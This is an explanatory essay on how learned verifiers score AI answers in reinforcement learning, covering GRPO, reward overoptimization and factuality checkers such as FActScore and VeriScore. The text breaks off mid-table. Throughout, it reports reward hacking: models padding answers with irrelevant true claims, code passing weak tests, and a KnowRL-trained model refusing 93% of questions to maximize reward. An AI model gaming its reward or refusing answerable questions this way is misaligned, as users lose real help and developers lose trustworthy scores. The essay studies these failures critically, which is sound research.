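# Learned verifiers for tasks without an answer key: how they reward AI models and how confabulation gets past them

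## What makes an answer checkable, and what replaces the check when it is not

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task many times and receives a score for each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. With language models, this has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can do the scoring. But people also make many open-ended requests, such as for advice, explanations, brainstorming and fiction. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that these make up 56.4% of real use. To train on such requests, developers often use scores from another language model, which also makes mistakes.

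### Three tasks

A sum, a written proof, and a memo advising a company to enter a new market each need a verifier, which is the program, person or model that accepts, rejects or scores the answer. The three tasks differ in what the verifier can use to judge the answer.

The AI researcher Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. The check is easy only if somebody has already worked out the sum and stored it, because a program can then compare the two strings. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this kind of check. The model has to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule can find it. For code, a set of tests replaces the stored answer.

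A proof is harder to check, because bad reasoning can reach a true conclusion and many proof questions state the conclusion at the outset. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but somebody has to read a proof written in ordinary prose. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 200 olympiad solutions by three leading models of that year. The solutions had 1,860 steps in all, and the work took more than 500 hours. The graders marked 58% of the steps correct, but whole proofs were correct much less often. Claude Sonnet 4 got over half its steps right, yet only 4 of its 72 solutions were flawless. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on training with proofs of this kind: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those."

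There is no stored answer for the memo and no rule for what counts as a valid step. A verifier can look up the sources, redo the arithmetic, check whether the memo deals with the obvious objections, and form an opinion of the advice. People find out whether the advice was good years later, if at all, because nobody can see how the company would have done by staying out of the market. Wei gives the similar example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which someone can propose in a second but would need years to test.

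According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek checked answers with rules or a compiler wherever it could. Where the correct answer was free-form text, a reward model (a model that outputs a score) compared the response with a reference answer. Where no definite right answer existed, as in creative writing, the reward model was given only the question and the response.

### How a score becomes training

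Researchers call the model in training the policy, and the number attached to each of its answers the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a program produces that number by checking the answer against a known result or test. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, which kept the objective of earlier methods but put a verification function where the reward model had been. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, training maximizes the average of

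v(x, y) − β · KL

where *v* is the program's score and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's outputs have drifted from those of the model it started as. The constant β sets the price of drifting. Usage has loosened since. The online textbook by Kyars, *What is RLVR?* (2026), also admits "other reliable forms of verification". The narrow sense is more useful, because whether a model's verdict is reliable is the very point in dispute.

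*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training algorithm. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores them, and computes an "advantage" for each, which is the answer's reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the policy attempts an addition problem four times and only answer A is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Answer A's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58.

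A verifier can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or rejecting a correct one (a false rejection). Either error shifts the advantages of every answer in the group.

| Verifier's behavior | A (right) | B (wrong) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| False acceptance of B | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| False rejection of A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
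| Both errors | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Suppose a group of four answers contains one correct answer. If the judge accepts one wrong answer, that answer earns the same reward as the correct one. If the judge instead rejects the correct answer, all four scores are equal and the group provides no training signal. If it makes both errors, training makes the policy more likely to give the wrong answer that was accepted. Errors do damage when they favor some answers over others. Adding the same bonus to every answer does no harm under GRPO, because the group's average score rises by the same amount.

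Later variants change the arithmetic but still depend on the verifier. Dr. GRPO, for example, corrects a bias that, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, can favor longer answers. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that the algorithms rely completely on the reward signal, and that even PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of graded reasoning steps, contains roughly 20% wrong labels. People would be too slow to do the grading instead. DeepSeekMath's training sampled 64 answers per question. The *Hard2Verify* graders took about two and a half hours per solution, and at that pace 64 proofs would take 160 hours.

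### When the score and the quality part ways

A learned verifier is a model that grades answers, whether developers trained it to grade or only prompted it to. Its score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for quality that the policy is trained on. To find out whether answers improve as the proxy reward rises, experimenters need a reference reward, a better measure of quality that they keep out of training. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving the answers.

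Programs that check answers can be hacked too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes incorrect code that passes by exploiting weak tests. DeepSeek evidently thought learned verifiers were riskier. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the team left them out of reasoning tasks because policies hack them during large-scale training.

The classic measurement comes from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton found human judgments too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this model to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. Then they optimized against the proxies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and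 keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first, peaked, and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

With *d* for the square root of the KL drift, the gold score *R* followed

- best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α reflects how fast quality improves at the start, and β reflects how much the proxy's errors reduce quality later. For best-of-*n*, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues guessed this formula from runs with *n* up to 1,000, then found that it held up to 60,000.

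Ordinary noise in the proxy would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would not make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will score length highly, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers well past the point where it helps anyone. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A penalty on drift did not raise the peak gold score, and acted much like stopping training early.

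The gold standard was itself a model, so the experiment doesn't capture any gap between the labels and what people really want. Gao and colleagues also considered their policies too weak to actively manipulate a proxy. For both reasons, the curve probably looks better than it would with stronger models and human goals.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examined how much extra data helps by repeating the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It derived a limit on the real gain proportional to √min(log M, K), where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and *K* is the allowed drift. Drift beyond about log *M* does not raise the limit and risks harm. Leaving constants aside, the formula implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range tested, raises the limit by only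 about 40%. The formula fit the results closely, though a plain logarithm did nearly as well for the smallest proxy, and the experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool instead of training a policy. I would therefore not rely on the exact shape of the curve, but the finding that gains grow slowly with data is more secure.

Sometimes the curve flattens instead of turning down. When Motwani and colleagues trained a model on short fiction against a fixed rubric, the training reward rose almost to its maximum. GPT-5.2, acting as an outside judge, compared the trained model with the untrained one, and the trained model's win rate fluctuated and stopped improving after a few hundred steps. A plateau like this is milder than a decline, but a developer who watched only the training reward would miss either one.

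### Is checking easier than producing?

Wei's "verifier's law" is the claim that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions for easy verification: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the score ranks solutions by degree instead of only passing or failing them.

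A sum with an answer key meets the first four, and averaging over many attempts supplies a graded score. For the memo, a language model acting as judge provides speed, volume and a ranking. It does not create agreement about what good strategy is, and it is an open question how closely its scores track quality. Andrej Karpathy, in a passage that Simon Willison (2025) reposted, adds that a practice environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start from the same place. A company that has entered a market cannot go back and try again under the same conditions.

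Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks and that these are easy to verify. He also notes that benchmarks that are hard to verify tend not to become popular. This weakens the inference considerably, because most hard-to-check tasks were never counted.

Training with a learned verifier also assumes that a model can judge answers better than it can write them. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, calls the advantage of evaluation over generation a very general principle. Motwani and colleagues define a testable version. A model has a generation-verification gap if, when it writes *N* answers and picks the best itself, its picks are on average better than a single random answer. In their fiction tests, two small models showed a gap from *N* = 2 upward, and it widened with more samples and with the larger model. However,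 a model that picks only slightly better than chance meets this definition and can still pass many bad answers.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic versions of the gap in *The Future of Facts*, and a strategy memo plausibly involves all three. Their experiments concern facts. When asked for basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. It was more accurate at checking scores, though it still rejected 20% of correct ones and accepted 12% of incorrect ones. The researchers also trained smaller models on invented facts and then changed the answers. The models learned to give the new answers but still accepted both the old and new ones when checking. A verifier with this problem would approve a memo that relied on last year's prices.

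Pandit and colleagues found that three models, when checking their own proofs, labeled a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is encouraging, but a verifier could match the share written correctly just by passing every step, because it would then agree with the human graders on exactly the steps that were right. Weaker verifiers in the study came close to passing every step.

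The assumption seems weakest where false statements are easy to produce. Wei himself cites Brandolini's law, the adage that refuting nonsense takes about ten times as much energy as producing it, and notes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. If each memo makes 40 factual claims, a group of 64 memos written for one prompt contains 2,560 claims to check in a single training step.

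Checking an answer can be harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will. Most computer scientists believe that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve, but this concerns only problems already selected for easy checking, so it does not show that checking is easier in general. Rejecting any answer the verifier cannot readily follow is a sensible safeguard for delegated work, but it also means rejecting more good answers, including some whose reasoning is difficult.

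### Confabulation, in the answer and in the verdict

A confabulation is a fluent false statement presented as fact. For example, a memo might cite a customer survey that nobody conducted, with a sample size and a percentage. The invented survey makes the memo read better, and a judge that does not check whether the survey exists may give the memo a higher score. Training on that score then makes invented surveys more common.

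The verdict can contain confabulation too. It may include a false claim that the memo omits the cost of entry, when the figure is in the third paragraph, and this leads to a false rejection. It may also describe the survey as well known when it does not exist, which leads to a false acceptance. Written reasons make a verdict easier to inspect, but they are also generated text, so someone or something has to check them.

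Developers need a substitute for the missing check unless skill at arithmetic and code carries over to memos on its own. They can split an answer into subclaims, single statements that a verifier checks one at a time. They can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and have a model mark whether each criterion is met. Or they can train a judge, a model that grades the whole answer.

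## Splitting an answer into factual subclaims and checking each one

Training on mathematics and code does not seem to make a model's factual claims more reliable, and it may make them less so. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compares two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on questions that call for long factual answers. Web searches supported 55.0% of DeepSeek-V3's claims but only 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's. The reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 13 points lower than Qwen 2.5 32B. The researchers suspect that the reinforcement learning was aimed at logical tasks and left out factual accuracy. To reward factual accuracy, a developer has to check it, usually by splitting an answer into subclaims and looking each one up.

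### One biography through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks for a biography of Ines Halloran, a botanist made up for this example. The policy writes: "Ines Halloran was an Irish botanist, born in Cork in 1902. She worked in Peru for eleven years and described 40 species of orchid there. Her notebooks are a lantern in a dark forest."

First, a language model called the decomposer extracts the subclaims. It drops the sentence about the lantern because no evidence could show it to be true or false. It also replaces "she" with the name and "there" with Peru so that each subclaim stands alone, since a search for "she described 40 species" would find nothing useful. A retriever then uses each subclaim as a search query to fetch passages from the web or a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. Finally, a language model reads each subclaim with its passages and decides whether they support it.

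| Subclaim | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ines Halloran was an Irish botanist | A museum page agrees | Supported |
| Ines Halloran was born in Cork | The museum page agrees | Supported |
| Ines Halloran was born in 1902 | No page gives a birth year | Unsupported |
| Ines Halloran worked in Peru for eleven years | An obituary agrees | Supported |
| Ines Halloran described 40 species of orchid in Peru | A catalogue lists 14 | Unsupported |

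The evidence supports three of the five subclaims, so the answer's factual precision is 0.6. The catalogue contradicts the figure of 40 species, and nobody found any evidence about the birth year, but both subclaims lower the score by the same amount.

This is still a learned verifier, because language models split the answer and judge the subclaims. But each judgment is easier because it is much narrower. A model only has to compare one sentence with a catalogue, whereas a judge grading the whole biography would have to pick out the number 40 as doubtful without being prompted. The extra steps can introduce errors, since the decomposer can garble a claim and the retriever can find a different Ines Halloran.

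### From FActScore to VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern. They defined an atomic fact as a short statement containing one piece of information, and scored an answer as

supported atomic facts / all atomic facts

A model's FActScore is the average of this fraction over the prompts it answers. "Supported" means supported by a chosen knowledge source, so the score does not measure truth in general. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists the assumptions behind the measure: whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, every fact matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. These assumptions are tolerable for biographies, but in a strategy memo a wrong market size would count no more than a misspelled street name.

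Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT scored only 58% on FActScore. They also built an automated version that estimated the score with an error below 2%, and used it on 6,500 answers that would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. The low error doesn't show that the automated version is accurate enough for training, because FActScore is an average over many answers, so a false acceptance in one can cancel a false rejection in another. Those errors don't cancel when a training algorithm such as GRPO compares individual answers.

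SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extended the method beyond biographies and Wikipedia. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE kept FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged but added a step that rewrites vague references and another that decides whether a claim is worth checking. SAFE searched Google for evidence. It also introduced F1@K, the harmonic mean of precision and a rough kind of recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target *K*, capped at 1. With *K* = 20, an answer whose only claim is supported has perfect precision but an F1@K of about 0.10. An answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 gets 0.90.

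Song and colleagues found several faults in SAFE's claim extraction. It produced claims like "3.2 is a number", and it split one sentence about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims that each counted toward the score. Its filter for claims worth verifying sometimes discarded verifiable ones. Their replacement, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details needed to identify it. Its decomposer receives up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can resolve pronouns during extraction, without a separate rewriting step. In 360 comparisons, human raters preferred SAFE's list of claims only 26 times. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor, builds on VeriScore because VeriScore handles more kinds of text.

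Rewarding a model for verified subclaims is nearly useless for fiction, because stories contain so few claims that can be checked. Song and colleagues counted 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence when GPT-4 wrote stories, compared with 2.31 when it continued passages from nonfiction books.

Explanations also contain claims that are hard to split usefully. One answer in the study stated that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. The search results mentioned the era and the tigers separately but never together, so the verifier marked the claim unsupported. The researchers also searched at length and found no evidence for or against it. Splitting such a claim further would not help, because every part could be true even if the whole claim were false.

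In the VeriScore paper, human annotators compared 320 claims with their search results and found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" category. A low VeriScore therefore mostly reflects claims for which the search was inconclusive.

### Training the model that does the splitting

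A decomposer can cut too finely or too coarsely. Very fine cuts produce trivial subclaims, each of which needs its own search. Very coarse ones leave a false detail inside a mostly true sentence, where the verifier can miss it. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, tried to train a decomposer to find the right level. They set five requirements for subclaims:

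- Each is about as detailed as the verifier handles best.
- Evidence could show each to be true or false.
- Each follows from the original sentence, with nothing added.
- Together they cover every checkable fact in the sentence.
- Each makes sense when read alone.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first learned to imitate about 13,700 examples from a much larger model. The examples showed how to find the checkable part of a sentence, make it self-contained, note relations such as cause or time, and only then split it. The researchers then trained the smaller model with GRPO, so the decomposer is the policy in this stage. Its reward is the sum of three terms, each between 0 and 1.

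One term rewards correct formatting. Another uses sentences that already carry a true or false label. The verifier gives each subclaim a probability of being supported, and *p* is the geometric mean of these probabilities. The reward is

1 − (p − ℓ)²

where ℓ is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. Suppose a false sentence yields two subclaims with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4. Then *p* is 0.6 and the reward is 0.64. If a better split isolates the false part, so that its probability falls to 0.1, *p* drops to 0.3 and the reward rises to 0.91. The remaining term is a checklist, in effect a small rubric. A judge marks whether each subclaim contains the necessary qualifiers, names its subject, adds nothing and so on.

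Without the checklist, the verifier term rewards the decomposer for splitting sentences into too few subclaims. A decomposer trained only on formatting and the verifier's verdicts produced 1.49 subclaims per sentence on one set of biographies, down from 2.00 before training. Verification improved on those biographies, which resembled the training data, but got worse on general-knowledge answers, where macro-F1 (a score that weights supported and unsupported items equally) fell from 68.6 to 64.9. Adding the imitation stage and the checklist recovered most of the loss, bringing the score to 67.2.

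Averaged over six tests, the full method scored 71.8, compared with 69.8 for VeriScore's prompt and 65.5 for FActScore's. It produced 8 subclaims per input, while FActScore's prompt produced 23. These gains are useful, but the pipeline still does poorly on long answers. On long responses from Microsoft's Copilot, the trained decomposer's balanced accuracy was only 55.5%, and guessing would give 50%. The method also needs labeled sentences, which are scarce in the domains where developers most want a substitute for an answer key.

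### Turning the checks into a reward

Factual precision makes a poor reward by itself, since a policy can raise it by saying less. One true claim scores 1/1, or 1.00, while an answer with 18 true claims out of 20 scores 0.90. An answer can also be accurate, detailed and beside the point. Chen and colleagues designed a reward to deal with both problems:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · [judged better than the reference answer]

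*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. The bracket equals 1 if a judge prefers the answer over one from a reference model and 0 otherwise, so the "reference answer" is a point of comparison and may be wrong. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

Adding 1 to the denominator avoids division by zero and reverses the ranking of the two answers above. The single true claim now scores 1/2, or 0.50, and the longer answer scores 18/21, or 0.86. But the incentive to add claims fades quickly, since doubling the longer answer to 36 true claims out of 40 raises its score only to 0.88. The logarithmic term rewards further detail, and the judge's term is meant to reward relevance.

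Speed was another obstacle, because the original VeriScore took about two minutes to check an answer. The researchers cut this to under five seconds by running the extractions, searches and verdicts in parallel. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different versions of the reward and used GPT-4o to compare the resulting answers with those of the model before training.

| Reward used in training | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate over the starting model |
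|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone gained 24.7 points but won only 43.5% of comparisons. Adding a reward for detail produced the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. The researchers found that those answers contained true general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

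Adding the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by 1.6 points. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model, so the detail term has a weight of zero in their headline results.

The relevance term has a limited effect because it adds only 0.1. Suppose an answer about Wildes makes 20 claims, of which 16 are supported, and the judge prefers it to the reference answer. It scores 16/21 + 0.1, or 0.86. An essay on immigration law with 27 supported claims out of 28 scores 27/29, or 0.93, even though the judge rejects it. The bonus can determine which of two similarly accurate answers scores higher, which may explain why it helped in the ablation, but a policy with little knowledge of Wildes can still earn a higher reward by writing about something else.

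It is also unclear how much of the gain in precision is real. Chen and colleagues used VeriScore for both the training reward and the test, though the test version ran on different models. GPT-4o independently judged helpfulness, but no person checked the answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have learned the quirks of the verification system.

### Five methods under one test

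In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce five methods for training models to be factual, including this one. They rebuilt each method in its original setting as closely as the released code and data allowed, but none reproduced in full.

| Method | What it rewards | What happened in the reproduction |
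|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Answers with higher factual precision than their rivals | Factual gain held up, but the win rate for helpfulness was 37.7%, against a published 51.2% |
| FactAlign | Answers whose SAFE score beats the model's average | The released model beat its base by 2.7 points, but a smaller model, retrained without some of the original data, lost 2.6 |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, refusals over wrong answers, and facts in the reasoning | The released model's gain held up, but it refused 93% of questions |
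| Chen and colleagues' reward | Precision and relevance, as above | Precision rose by 1.1 and 2.8 points on two tests, against published gains of about 20 |
| FAITH | Answers that fit an estimate of what the model knows | Average gain of 0.3 points, against a published 1.2 |

KnowRL shows how easily a factual score can mislead. The released model's accuracy on a set of 500 short questions, not counting refusals, rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, slightly more than its developers had reported. But the number of correct answers fell from 9 to 2, because the trained model attempted few of the questions.

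This behavior is unsurprising because the reward is +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal. If the chance of being right is *p*, attempting the question has an expected reward of 3*p* − 1, so refusing has a higher expected reward whenever *p* is below two-thirds. In Amatya and colleagues' own runs, the policy ended up refusing nearly everything unless they used both the method's preliminary training and a low learning rate.

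For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained all five methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on two sets of short questions and two of long answers. No method significantly beat the untrained model, with two small exceptions. FAITH had higher precision on biographies after a filter removed irrelevant claims, but its biographies averaged three words and 0.4 supported claims. The model trained on Chen and colleagues' reward gained 0.017 in F1@K on biographies after the same filtering, but the gain was no longer significant when the researchers changed *K* from 20 to 23.

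Amatya and colleagues found that Chen and colleagues' reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography. In one response, the model first said it had no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. The response's precision term was 0.93. Another response, to a request for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa, shifted to facts about the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67. Removing irrelevant claims cut precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that answered at length.

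These examples show that padding increases the reward, but not that training caused much of the padding. On biographies, the filter lowered precision by 6.8 points for the untrained model and only 4.1 points for the model trained on Chen and colleagues' reward. On the other set of long answers, the trained model lost more, 15.3 points compared with 12.7 for the untrained model. The filter was also too strict. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of the filter's decisions to remove a claim. The amount of padding is therefore probably smaller than the drop in precision implies.

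The reproduction is also a weak test of what Chen and colleagues' method can do when fully trained. It used 400 training steps where the original used about 3,700, and adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The average proxy reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, which is too little to show whether the proxy would eventually have helped or misled the policy. Amatya and colleagues say that their result applies to a tenth of the training budget and not to the method as a whole. They trained each method only once, and had to replace several components that the original teams had not released.

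The published gains of about 20 points may still be real, but nobody outside the original team has reproduced them, and the scoring is less reliable than those gains suggest. When the researchers scored the same responses twice, fewer than half of the responses produced the same list of claims both times.

### All-or-nothing rewards and the model's own knowledge

Partial credit rewards padding because each additional true claim lowers the proportion of false ones. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between an answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any. The verifier reads the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims, which makes checking two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

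On the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the binary reward cut the share of unsupported claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, and a VeriScore reward cut it to 40.6%. The two rewards differed more in their effect on answer quality. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares open-ended answers, the score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward and to 42.2 with VeriScore. Tong Chen and colleagues mention no relevance bonus in their VeriScore baseline, so we cannot tell from this comparison how the binary reward would fare against Xilun Chen and colleagues' full formula.

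They also trained a model on scores from a judge that rated overall quality, and the share of unsupported claims rose to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised that judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. This is the best argument for the extra work of checking facts separately.

After training with the binary reward, the average number of claims in the model's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly dropped incorrect ones. On short questions about obscure facts, it declined to answer 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%.

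However, an empty answer contains no contradictions, so it receives the maximum reward. Only the penalty for drifting from the original model discourages such answers. In one ablation, with the penalty's weight β set to 0.001, the policy learned to give short, uninformative answers, and tripling β restored the detail.

The pressure toward brevity grows with the length of the task. If each claim in a memo has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, a memo with 10 claims has no errors 60% of the time, and one with 40 claims only 13% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the 40-claim memo would have no errors 1.5% of the time. Most groups of eight such memos would then contain no passing answer, and those groups would provide no training signal for GRPO.

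*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also compared the two rewards and reported much smaller gains from both. Qwen3-8B's F1@K score over five benchmarks was 65.6 before training, 65.2 after training with a VeriScore reward and 65.8 with the binary one. Llama-3.1-8B gained more, going from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward. F1@K penalizes short answers and a plain error rate does not, which could explain some of the disagreement about Qwen3-8B, but not all of it, because the number of correct claims hardly fell in Tong Chen and colleagues' biographies. The gains apparently depend on details of the setup that neither team has identified.

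Luo and colleagues instead use the checks to write training examples. They score each step of a model's reasoning with VeriScore and label it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer so that it relies only on the reliable steps, and the model learns to produce both the labels and the cautious answer. This raised Qwen3-8B's score to 69.1 and Llama-3.1-8B's to 71.8. Because the model imitates fixed examples at this stage, it has less opportunity to learn to fool the verifier, but any mistakes in VeriScore's labels end up in the examples.

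A different approach does most of the checking before training starts. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sample eight answers to each question from the starting model, extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. The supported claims form a list of facts the model can state. The researchers also use both the supported and refuted claims to train a small model to score truthfulness. During reinforcement learning, an answer earns reward for covering the facts on the list, for not contradicting them, and for making claims that the small model rates as truthful. This stage requires no searches, and computing the reward takes about a fifth as long as with FActScore.

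The parts of this reward trade off against each other. Training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the truthfulness score alone raised its FActScore from 47% to 70%, but its recall on one benchmark fell from 0.66 to 0.37, and a judge preferred its answers to the starting model's only 15% of the time on the hardest set of questions. When the model was trained on the list of facts alone, the judge preferred it to the starting model by a wide margin, but its precision fell below the starting model's on three of the four benchmarks. Training on a mixture gave a FActScore of 61% and better recall than the starting model on all three benchmarks that measured recall.

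Li and colleagues acknowledge that this training teaches a model to express knowledge it already has, without adding any. If the starting model has learned something false and the Wikipedia check misses it, training will reinforce the error.

### When the evidence is wrong or silent

All of these methods inherit the faults of their sources. If the museum page is wrong about Ines Halloran and she was really born in Limerick, the policy earns reward for repeating the mistake and loses it for giving the right answer. Sources openly disagreed on only 7 of the 320 claims in Song and colleagues' sample. But they searched for each claim as written, which tends to bring up pages that share its assumptions, and an error copied by every page would not show up as a disagreement.

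Claims that the sources don't address are much more common than claims they show to be wrong, and the methods treat unaddressed claims in opposite ways. VeriScore requires support, so it counts a true claim as unsupported if nobody has written about it online. In Amatya and colleagues' hand-labeled sample, where the two annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Training a policy on such verdicts rewards it for sticking to well-documented facts, regardless of what the question calls for.

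The choice of source can decide whether a method appears to work. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points, because Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web had supported. The model trained on Xilun Chen and colleagues' reward scored slightly below the untrained model when checked against the web, but significantly above it when checked against Wikipedia.

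The binary reward penalizes only contradictions, so a claim passes if the sources don't mention it. This protects invented claims as well as true but obscure ones. A rule requiring support would have failed 45% of the claims that Song and colleagues' annotators examined, while a rule against contradictions would have failed only 3%. Tong Chen and colleagues gave their verifier longer passages than the search snippets in that study, and their training did reduce unsupported claims, so the verifier must have caught a fair number of errors. Most of those errors would have been about subjects that other people had written about.

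An invented customer survey is harder to catch. No document mentions it, so none contradicts it, and the binary reward does not penalize it. VeriScore would mark it unsupported, but it would do the same to a real survey that the company never published. The verifier would need access to the company's own records to tell the two apart, because searching more of the web would not help.

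## When every part passes and the conclusion is still wrong

A biography is mostly a list of facts. One wrong date doesn't make the other facts less true, so it is reasonable to score a biography by the share of its claims that are true. A memo advising a company to enter a foreign market is an argument, and one false claim can make its conclusion wrong. Suppose the memo makes 31 factual claims and 30 are true, including those about the size of the market, the competitors' prices and the cost of a warehouse. The false one is that a foreign company can get a license to sell there. Factual precision is 30/31, or 97%, but the advice is wrong because the company can't legally sell there.

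### Averages and chains

If a conclusion needs every step, its support depends on the chance that all the steps hold. For twenty independent steps, each 99% reliable, that chance is only 82% (0.99²⁰). If the steps aren't independent, it still lies between 80% and 99%. It is higher when errors tend to occur together, and it can't fall below 80% because twenty risks of 1% add up to at most 20%.

An all-or-nothing reward avoids the averaging, but the verifier's mistakes add up over the steps. A verifier that rejects 5% of true steps will reject a sound 20-step argument 64% of the time.

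Many arguments rest on several independent reasons rather than a chain of steps. If a memo gives four reasons for entering a market, and any one of them would be enough, the advice still holds when three are false. To score an argument, a verifier needs to take into account how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. The usual pipeline of extraction, search and verdict loses that information when it splits the answer into subclaims.

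### Errors that no subclaim states

The memo may leave out that the largest customers have just signed five-year contracts with a rival. It may accurately describe a survey of shoppers in the capital, then draw a conclusion about the whole country. It may correctly report that a competitor cut its prices in March and that its sales rose in April, and treat the price cut as the cause. A verifier that looks up each sentence would pass all of this. A decomposer can't extract a fact that the memo omits. A good one can turn a causal link into a subclaim if the memo states it outright, but writers often leave readers to infer the link.

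A judge that reads the whole answer could notice a gap, but Park, Deng and colleagues found in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) that people and models often fail to. They first confirmed that written explanations of moral judgments about 400 pictured scenarios were sound. Then they damaged some by removing a premise, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail. Each of 800 participants read one explanation and said whether it contained an error.

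| What the explanation contained | People who reported an error | Detection rate, range over six models |
|---|---|---|
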